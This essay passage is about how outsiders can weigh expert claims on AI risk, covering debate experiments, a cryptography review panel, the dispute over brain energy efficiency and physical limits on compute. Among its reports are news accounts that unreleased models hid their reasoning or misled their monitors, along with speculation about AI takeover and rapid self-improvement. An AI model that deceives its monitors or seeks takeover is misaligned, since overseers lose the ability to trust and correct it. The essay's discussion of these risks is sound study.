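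Goldman also warns against siding with the larger group when experts are divided, because a smaller group can outweigh it if its members are more reliable and more independent. He would not expect a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

### When it takes an expert to recognise one

Some philosophers doubt that novices can use a list like Goldman's. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that applying such criteria takes expertise. For example, a listener judging whether LeCun has answered Hinton has to tell a real answer from a change of subject, and on a technical point that may require knowledge the listener lacks.

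In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers*, Nguyen (2020) describes this problem as worst in "cognitive islands", subjects in which only an expert can recognise another expert. A subject is an island if non-experts have no way to test for expertise in it and it has no link to another subject that has such a test. Medicine is not an island, because patients can see whether they recover. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and art.

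The danger of AI meets the first condition, since nobody can test a forecast of extinction. It meets the second only in part, because the argument draws on machine learning and computer security, where outsiders can see some results for themselves, such as whether a model solves a problem or an agent escapes from an enclosure. These results help an outsider recognise people who understand current systems, but they help much less with claims about a superintelligence's goals.

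Nguyen worries that novices will fall into a "runaway echo chamber" in subjects where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Someone with poor judgement picks a bad expert, learns from that expert what good reasoning looks like, and uses those lessons to pick the next one. Each choice seems to confirm the previous one, so the person feels they are becoming a better judge. An outsider who begins with a vague fear of AI could end up trusting only the most alarmed writers, and one who begins by finding the subject silly could end up trusting only people who mock it.

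Nguyen argues that novices still have some resources for finding experts on an island, but that relying on them is unusually risky. An outsider could reduce the risk by reading the strongest writers on the other side before trusting any on their own side.

### Experiments on non-expert judges

Rein and colleagues (2023) measured how far intelligence and the internet can make up for missing expertise. They built GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

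Each question had four possible answers, so someone who knew nothing would get 25% by guessing. If people guess whenever they do not know, the share of questions they really know is

(65% − 25%) / 75% ≈ 53% for the experts, and

(34% − 25%) / 75% = 12% for the others.

The gap between experts and non-experts is larger than it would be on ordinary science questions, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. Still, the result suggests that outsiders may struggle to settle a technical point about AI with an evening of searching.

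An outsider may judge better after hearing two informed people argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about a story they could not read. Two language models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without this help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, presumably because the story contained better quotations for the true answer than for the false one.

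Hearing experts argue can help a non-expert judge between them, but the benefit is clearest when the experts have a text to quote. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones on a range of tasks. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for a side picked at random. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed. No such text contains the answer to whether AI will escape human control, so debate may not help as much with that question.

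AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal experiment made up of four polls, with about 570 American participants in total and 500 in the largest poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless. They then read one argument that AI is dangerous, rated it and gave a new estimate. In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same.

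Those percentages mean about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If all 175 had moved in a random direction, the difference between the two groups would typically be about √175, or 13 people. The actual difference was 25, only about twice that, so the poll is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. A reader pointed out that each counterargument could have had a reply below it, which might have cancelled or reversed the effect. The opinion a reader ends up with may therefore depend on who had the last word, though this matters less in a debate with equal turns.

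AI Impacts also included a fake argument, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Many participants probably weren't reading closely, so the polls understate what a careful reader could do. But legislators and voters who skim a page about AI may not do much better.

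The argument that experts are worried did worst. It included a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe, but participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A reader suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' number. That would be a sensible way to defer to experts, even though the argument was meant to alarm participants.

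### Whether an AI assistant can stand in for expertise

Language models now outscore human experts on GPQA, so an outsider can get a good answer to many graduate science questions by asking one. The same model may be less reliable on whether Hinton or LeCun is right, because training works best on questions whose answers someone can check, and GPQA comes with an answer key.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on a kind of judgement that has no answer key. They used a Claude model to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. They then showed models 92 pairs of proposals and counted how often each model preferred the one the researchers had scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

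With 92 pairs, a model that tossed a coin would average 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

A score of 60% is therefore 1.9 standard deviations above chance. That would be moderately good evidence of skill if only one model had been tested, but it is weaker for the best of many, because the best of many random guessers would also score well above 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of how well AI agents complete tasks. A model that does well on such tests may be no better than chance at picking the more promising safety project.

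The safety researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The figure rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements in pairs and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. It reached 77% when the comparisons were limited to pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Some of the early disagreements were about which methods would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. An outsider who asks one safety researcher for an opinion may therefore get something close to a coin toss. An opinion that has survived a discussion deserves more weight.

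A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 had little room to reason and no web search. Models might do better with more time. Judging research plans, as the test requires, is also different from judging whether AI is dangerous.

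Two of Goldman's worries also apply to AI assistants. The companies that train them have a financial interest in what people believe about AI, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether training has biased the answers. A million people who ask the same model also get essentially one opinion. Asking a rival company's model adds less than it seems to, because both models learned from much of the same text. Assistants are more useful for narrower jobs, such as explaining a term, checking a calculation or finding the best reply to an argument the user already finds convincing.

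### Expertise without access, and access with interests

A person can have all the relevant training and still lack the evidence. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government but are not publishing their methods. Chris Peikert, a leading cryptographer, knows far more about cryptography than most people at an AI company, but he cannot check such a result without seeing it. In November, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), he called on AI companies to give academic cryptographers their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

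The same gap exists for claims about danger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described AI's power as increasingly outpacing human control over it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reported that some of the companies' internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Nobody outside the companies can examine those models, so on this point a junior employee may have better evidence than Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

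These employees gain some credibility under Goldman's test of interests, because people who speak against their own financial interest are usually more believable. Staff at AI companies often own shares, and a warning that the products are unsafe could lower the shares' value. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the day the article came out, although the article may not have been the reason.

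But employees can also benefit from raising alarm, because a frightening model is also impressive and a safety team gains influence when colleagues are worried. Two dozen people at two companies are not independent witnesses if they have heard the same stories from one another. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that they also disagree about the remedy. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The employees' accounts are fairly good evidence about how the models behave, but much weaker evidence about whether that behaviour will lead to a catastrophe, because seeing an unreleased model does not make anyone an expert on that.

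Governments can get access without relying on employees. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before companies release them, and it does not profit from selling them. In December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. They solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The institute had underestimated how fast the models would improve, but its test shows what they can do in terms an outsider can understand. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two members of the US Congress asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption with the companies and the security agencies.

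### What an expert panel can do for everyone else

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had broken the encryption that protects banking and private messages. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides information in many-dimensional grids of points and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. One paper described a new quantum attack, which a legislator or a bank manager could not have judged.

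The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its verdict the same day. Several members had been studying the results since 16 November, when Anthropic shared them privately. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains in about a page that, against the current US standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Against the weakest version of either standard, it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) quantum operations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

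The panel also explained that the result still matters because, if engineers made these systems larger in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects someone to improve the attack. An outsider who doesn't know what a lattice is can still follow its advice that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can and make their systems easy to change.

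Small errors in the retelling did little harm. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of quantum bits, while the panel had meant operations, but a listener would have reached the right conclusion either way.

Cryptographers are unusually well placed to do this because they agree on what counts as a proof and on how to estimate the resources an attack needs, so 21 people can examine the same result and expect to reach the same answer. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even a computer-checked proof does not by itself show what a result means for security. The panel provided that explanation. It used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack needs, which is probably safer than asking them for the verdict.

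The panel has weaknesses when judged by Goldman's list. Some members work with companies whose products depend on cryptography. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* reports that CIRG's website does not explain how the group chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. The panel also arrived too late to prevent a scare. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the papers early, complained in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public.

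The panel's most serious limitation was that it could assess only what Anthropic had shown it. After the papers came out, NPR, which Anthropic helps to fund, reported that fears of a finding that would make modern cryptography useless had proved unfounded. The joint statement five days later showed that the rumours had been partly right. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, though they said these were not an immediate threat to the public. Those weaknesses had nothing to do with lattices. The panel had made no mistake, but people were wrong to treat its verdict as an answer to all the rumours.

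The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, attempts something similar for AI risk as a whole. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and it describes the evidence and the disagreements for policymakers. Bengio has taken a public position on the danger, which is a reason for caution under Goldman's test of interests, but having so many contributors makes it harder for one person's view to dominate. The report is slower than the cryptographers' panel and gives no comparable verdict. No accepted calculation shows how far current AI is from causing a catastrophe, so the contributors cannot settle their differences as the cryptographers could.

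A quick panel could still help with narrower questions about AI. When employees report that an unreleased model has deceived the people monitoring it, independent specialists could examine the model and publish a page on what it did, how often and under what conditions. They would need access to the model and to the tests it passed as well as those it failed. Outsiders can also commission a check of a single technical claim, as a LessWrong member did by offering a small prize for an examination of Cannell's claims about the brain's energy efficiency.

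## Energy limits and the dispute over the human brain's efficiency

Cannell's claims are about how much energy thinking requires, a subject outsiders can largely follow without knowing machine learning. Its starting point is a law of physics that applies to every computer, including the brain. If the brain already used close to the least energy physics allows, AI could not pull far ahead of people just by using energy more efficiently.

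### The least energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Another physicist, Jess Riedel, explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* that this follows almost directly from the definition of temperature. Entropy measures how many different states a system could be in. Total entropy never falls, so a computer that lowers its own entropy by erasing information must add at least as much to its surroundings. The temperature of the surroundings is the energy this takes per unit of entropy.

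Before a computer erases a memory cell, the cell could hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it always holds a 0. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Going from two possible states to one therefore lowers the cell's entropy by

k ln 2 − k ln 1 = k ln 2.

The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. At a temperature T, this takes an energy of at least kT ln 2, which is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, it comes to

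(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, can therefore erase at most 1 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that only an infinitely slow computer could reach the limit, so no working computer would. A colder computer can erase bits with less energy, but on Earth this saves nothing overall, because the refrigerator that moves the heat back into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the colder computer saves.

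### From bits to arithmetic

AI developers count arithmetic operations, and each operation involves many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule conventional chips could ever perform. They based the estimate on operations on 4-bit numbers, which are short and take little energy to process but are precise enough for some AI work.

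An operation of this kind switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps 3,000 on a realistic chip. Each switch needs much more than the Landauer energy, because otherwise random heat would flip transistors by accident. Ho and colleagues assume each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer energy. They then add the energy lost in charging the wires and through current leaking from idle transistors. The first four rows of the table add assumptions one at a time.

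| Assumption | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Each operation erases one bit at the Landauer limit | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Each operation erases 30 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transistors switch reliably, and chips need some extra circuitry | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Wires and leakage use energy too | about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| For comparison: Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023 | about 2.3 × 10¹³ |

The H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses about 700 watts, so it does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times the circuitry needed for 4-bit numbers, so the last row multiplies that figure by 16. That left room for conventional chips to become about 200 times more efficient. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as Ho and colleagues report for recent AI chips, engineers would use up that room in about 21 years.

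Other estimates of the practical floor differ a lot. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation for conventional chips, or only 10¹³ operations per joule, and reports that progress is already flattening. The two estimates probably differ partly because they count different kinds of operation. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), however, neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could run on transistors that switch less reliably and use less energy.

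Comparing the limit with the finished answer gives a much larger gap. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that current AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, although a single logic gate uses only 10³ to 10⁶ times the Landauer energy. The larger number comes from counting only the fragment of text that the model produces and treating the roughly 10¹² operations behind it as waste. Nobody knows how to produce the text without those operations, so the larger number does not show how much engineers could improve the hardware.

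### How the brain compares

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature the Landauer limit allows it to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the real number is probably far lower, because most brain processes, such as keeping cells alive, produce entropy without computing anything. Some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

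A computer might match what the brain does with much less arithmetic than that. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered several methods. His main estimate starts from the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. If it takes between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce what a signal does, including its part in learning, the total is

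from 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹. He is a philosopher by training and warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. A computer would also need enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

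Dividing 10¹⁵ operations a second by 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 35 times the H100's figure for 16-bit numbers. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the chip would be about three times as efficient as the brain, and at the top, the brain would be about 3,500 times as efficient. The comparison is loose because Carlsmith estimated what a computer would need to match the brain, not how much the brain computes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware. *More than MACs* (2025) counts signals at synapses and finds most of 170 AI chips less efficient than the brain, but suggests the gap may be closing fast.

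### Why a reversible computer escapes the limit

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. A standard AND gate, a basic part of computer chips, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and must give off heat. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so the limit sets no minimum energy for it.

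A computer that never erased anything would soon fill its memory. The physicist Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state without erasing it. According to Riedel, a computation done this way takes at worst two or three times as long and needs only modest extra memory. The computer may still have to erase the input and the answer eventually, but these are usually tiny compared with the data produced in between.

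Avoiding erasure is not yet worthwhile, because current chips lose far more energy in other ways. Cannell considers reversible computing almost impractical. He argues that errors would build up, that correcting them means erasing bits, and that the machines would be much larger or slower than ordinary ones. But these are engineering problems, and no law of physics prevents engineers from solving them.

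### Half a million times or ten times

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. His main reason was that a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) back across its membrane after every signal. He concluded that an AI could be much more efficient than a brain.

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) called this a basic mistake. Cannell's earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, had explained why the brain's efficiency matters. If computers can become a million times as efficient as the brain, the first AI to match a human could still improve greatly, and might do so very quickly by redesigning its own hardware. If the brain is near the practical limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains by the time they match it. It would then be implausible for a machine of human ability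 to become vastly superhuman within days.

Cannell's estimate rests on his view that each signal at a synapse does the work of multiplying two 8-bit numbers. He thinks the synapse does this with analogue signals, in which the amount of charge represents the size of the number. Random variation in a flow of N charged particles is about √N, so a signal accurate to one part in 256, the precision of 8 bits, needs about 256² ≈ 65,000 particles. Cannell uses 100,000, each of which needs about three times the Landauer energy, so a multiplication takes at least 300,000 times the Landauer energy.

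By Cannell's count, the brain handles 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such signals a second on about 10 watts, so each signal uses 3 million to 30 million times the Landauer energy. If a signal only requires erasing one bit, the brain is even more wasteful than Yudkowsky thought, but if it requires 300,000 times the Landauer energy, the brain uses 10 to 100 times the minimum. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what the brain computes and how, which the Landauer limit cannot settle.

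The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. One objection was to Cannell's claim that storing a bit reliably takes up to 50 times the Landauer energy and that erasing the bit wastes all of that energy. DaemonicSigil pointed out that a machine can in principle recover most of it. Cannell answered that conventional computers do not.

DaemonicSigil also objected that nothing in physics requires analogue signals. A digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers for about 16 times the Landauer energy, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. But this counts only the energy needed to discard the 16 bits of input, so everything inside the multiplier would have to be reversible. For conventional chips, Cannell's number looks about right. Ho and colleagues estimated a limit equivalent to about 74,000 times the Landauer energy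 for a 4-bit operation. An 8-bit multiplication takes about four times the circuitry, which again gives roughly 300,000 times the Landauer energy. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the close match is partly luck.

The critics were more successful on wiring. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next, using energy for each copy. He estimated that sending one bit along a millimetre of wire takes at least about 10⁻¹⁴ joules. DaemonicSigil replied that moving a bit does not erase it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, another critic, argued that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, the whole wire rises almost together, so its parts never hold different bits and there is nothing to erase.

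A user called spxtr tested the claim on a real product, a thick cable for radio signals. If someone feeds one watt into 100 metres of it, 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way. By a standard formula, the cable can carry at most about 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits a second. The heat per bit per millimetre (100 metres is 10⁵ millimetres) is therefore

0.906 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules,

which is more than 150 times below Cannell's minimum. A cable is much thicker than the wires in a chip, and spxtr agreed that those wires do use about as much energy as Cannell said. But the reason is a range of engineering constraints, and not a law of physics.

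Under this pressure, Cannell agreed that he should say the brain is near the limits for "conventional computation", which he said he had nearly always meant. One critic thought he needed the stronger claim to refute Yudkowsky. Cannell compared himself to someone who calculates that a bomb test will not ignite the atmosphere, and who need not prove that no future technology ever could. The comparison is fair if the question is only what an AI could do within days on existing hardware. But the narrower claim is a forecast about engineering, because a physical limit would hold for any technology.

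The forecast also leaves out software, though an AI could improve its own methods without a more efficient chip. Cannell replied that evolution had refined the brain's way of learning for as long as it had refined the cells, so there is probably little room for improvement there either. He admitted that this part of his case is softer and less quantitative. Even if evolution refined both, it selected for survival, and the way of learning that best serves survival may not be the best one for designing chips or writing software.

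### A brain the size of a factory

Even if Cannell is right about everything, including the wires, an AI can use as much space and electricity as its owners will pay for, whereas a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence could just make "a brain the size of a factory".

In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes estimated the cost of running an AI that matched a human but used 1,000 times as much power as the brain. It would need about 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $2 an hour, less than the US minimum wage. Cannell estimated only about one kilowatt per AI in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. A large power station produces about a gigawatt, enough to run 50,000 AIs by Byrnes's estimate or a million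 by Cannell's.

Cannell answered that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. He also thought chips would run out long before electricity. Byrnes agreed about the chips, but thought even 5,000 machines with human-level minds could be enough for a takeover, since Hitler and Stalin each gained power with only one human brain.

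A large machine could think faster as well. Cannell calculated that a computer built like a brain but running a million times as fast would use about 10 megawatts. If it were the size of a brain, it would become hotter than the surface of the Sun. Engineers could spread it over a building to cool it, but its signals would then have further to travel, which would slow it somewhat. Supplying the power would not be an obstacle, because 10 megawatts is a hundredth of a large power station's output.

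Cannell's best point against the factory is that it takes time to build. A company cannot multiply its supply of chips by ten overnight, so needing more of them would slow down a runaway. That matters to Yudkowsky's story of a sudden takeover, but much less to a gradual one. Cannell does not think AI is safe either. If it ever causes human extinction, he expects it to do so by slowly outcompeting people economically.

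### What the prize money bought

The LessWrong reader who offered the $250 prize in April 2023 was impressed by Cannell's analysis but could not tell whether it was correct. The organiser promised to judge only whether an entry engaged seriously with the technical claims and moved the debate forward, not who was right. Cannell offered to match the prize money.

Three months later, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced prizes of $150 each for DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil. Erdil had helped both sides identify their exact disagreements and had suggested testing the claim on a cable. The contest had attracted more than 100 detailed comments. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, had become much more sceptical and thought the model of wires as tiles was probably wrong, but still found many of Cannell's points about the design of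 brains and computers sensible.

The contest was a bargain at $600. Few outsiders could have found the flaw in the wire model, but anyone who knows some physics can check the calculation about the cable. The contest also got Cannell to respond in public to people who knew electronics well, the kind of exchange Goldman thinks a novice can learn from.

It was still a layperson's verdict. When announcing the prize, the organiser had dismissed DaemonicSigil's post as not seriously engaging with the technical material, but DaemonicSigil later won a share. The rules also favoured critics, because someone who checked the analysis and found nothing wrong would have had little new to say. Byrnes and Cannell never agreed. According to Byrnes, each kept using his own model of a wire to explain why the other could not be right.

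The larger problem is that the organiser excluded the question that matters most to other outsiders: whether the brain's efficiency affects how dangerous AI is. Byrnes had said at the start that the energy argument did not seem to decide anything, and he joined in only after the organiser encouraged him. Anyone commissioning a check should first ask whether the answer could change a decision.

### Would a superintelligence need too much power?

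Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that a superintelligence built with present chip technology would need far more power than any country produces, which is a bolder claim than Cannell's. They estimate this power by multiplying four numbers: the power of a human brain (12 watts), how many times less efficient computers are than brains, the number of brains the machine has to match, and how far it has to surpass them. They use 3 for the last number because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

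The second number decides the result. It comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates parts of a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million nerve cells took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many cells, so Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than life, so they multiply by that too and conclude that computers are 2.7 × 10¹³ times less efficient than brains. To surpass one person, a machine would then need

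12 × (2.7 × 10¹³) × 3 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts,

about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To surpass all 8 billion people together it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the Sun's entire output.

Stiefel and Coggan divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and get 9 × 10⁸, but the correct answer is 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting the error reduces their results to a quarter of the original values, though the power needed to surpass one person would still be about 200 times the American capacity.

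The serious problem with Stiefel and Coggan's argument is the assumption that an intelligent machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of living cells, and as inefficiently as the computers of 2023. Simulating every feather of a bird in flight would take a huge computer, but an aircraft can fly without one. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, which would not be enough. Yet current AI systems do not simulate cells, and they already outscore human experts on difficult science questions while running on existing chips.

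Their equation gives a very different answer with Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Matching one brain would take a single H100 at full speed, or about 700 watts, and surpassing it by a factor of three would take about 2 kilowatts. Even at the top of his range, 10¹⁷, surpassing it by that factor would take only about 200 kilowatts. Surpassing all of humanity by the same factor would still take about 17 terawatts at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, or 14 times the American capacity. With the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think conventional chips can reach, it would take about 85 gigawatts, or 7% of that capacity. But a machine could be dangerous long before it surpassed all of humanity combined.

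Stiefel and Coggan do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that hardware modelled on biology might avoid the energy problem. Coggan has since worked on that idea with Chiel and other colleagues in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026). If such hardware succeeds, it will further weaken the energy argument against superintelligence.

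## How much more computing there can be, and how soon

A developer who cannot make chips more efficient can still buy more of them, or get more out of them with better software. A ceiling on AI therefore has to cover software, chip design and the number of chips together.

### A ceiling far above today's systems

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to add these up and estimate how much effective compute could still grow if physics were the only limit. It leaves out regulation and the diminishing returns that might stop progress much earlier. Forethought, a group that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note.

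| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | A comparison with human learning, and a guess about how far software could surpass it |
| Better chips | about 6 | The Landauer limit, and a guess about how many bits an operation must erase |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity, and the sunlight that reaches the planet |
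| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | about 9 more | The Sun's total output |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with the whole Sun. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithms have improved about threefold a year, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. Even if that pace could last, 23 orders would take about 21 years.

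The software figure starts from human learning. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, so that its training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. If each of those operations is as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would learn 10⁵ times less efficiently than a person, and better software could close that gap. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people are not the best possible learners. For instance, they spend little of their time on focused study, and the brain evolved through blind search. The possible software gain is therefore 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

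The figure for GPT-6 now looks too high. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, which would bring the largest runs to roughly 5 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. OpenAI has already released GPT-6, but on this trend nobody would train a model with 10²⁹ operations until late 2028. With 5 × 10²⁷ in place of 10²⁹, the gap between machine and person is

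log₁₀(5 × 10²⁷ / 10²⁴) ≈ 3.7 orders,

and the software line becomes 7.7 to 13.7 orders, with a middle of about 11. An error of a factor of 20 therefore removes little more than one order from a total of 23. The guess about how far software could surpass human learning matters much more, because it spans a factor of a million.

The chip estimate starts from a law of physics, the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erased bits per joule. Forethought then guesses that an operation erases about ten bits, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times today's 10¹³. Ten bits is a generous guess because it requires an almost reversible circuit, as DaemonicSigil's figure for a multiplication did. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could deliver only about two of these six orders of magnitude.

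Anyone can check the production lines with school physics. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply energy use by about 3,000. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, oceans included. Ordinary panels on a tenth of the world's land would supply nearer 30 times present use, which would take two orders off the line. The last nine orders are simple geometry. The fraction of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth is

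(Earth's radius / twice its distance from the Sun)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

so the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. The energy certainly exists, but it is a guess that anyone could build collectors around a star.

Even if effective compute can gain only 8 more orders of magnitude from software, 2 from chips and 3 from production on Earth, it could still grow ten-trillion-fold. On these numbers, the limit is much too high to rule out machines far more capable than people.

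### What could slow growth before 2030

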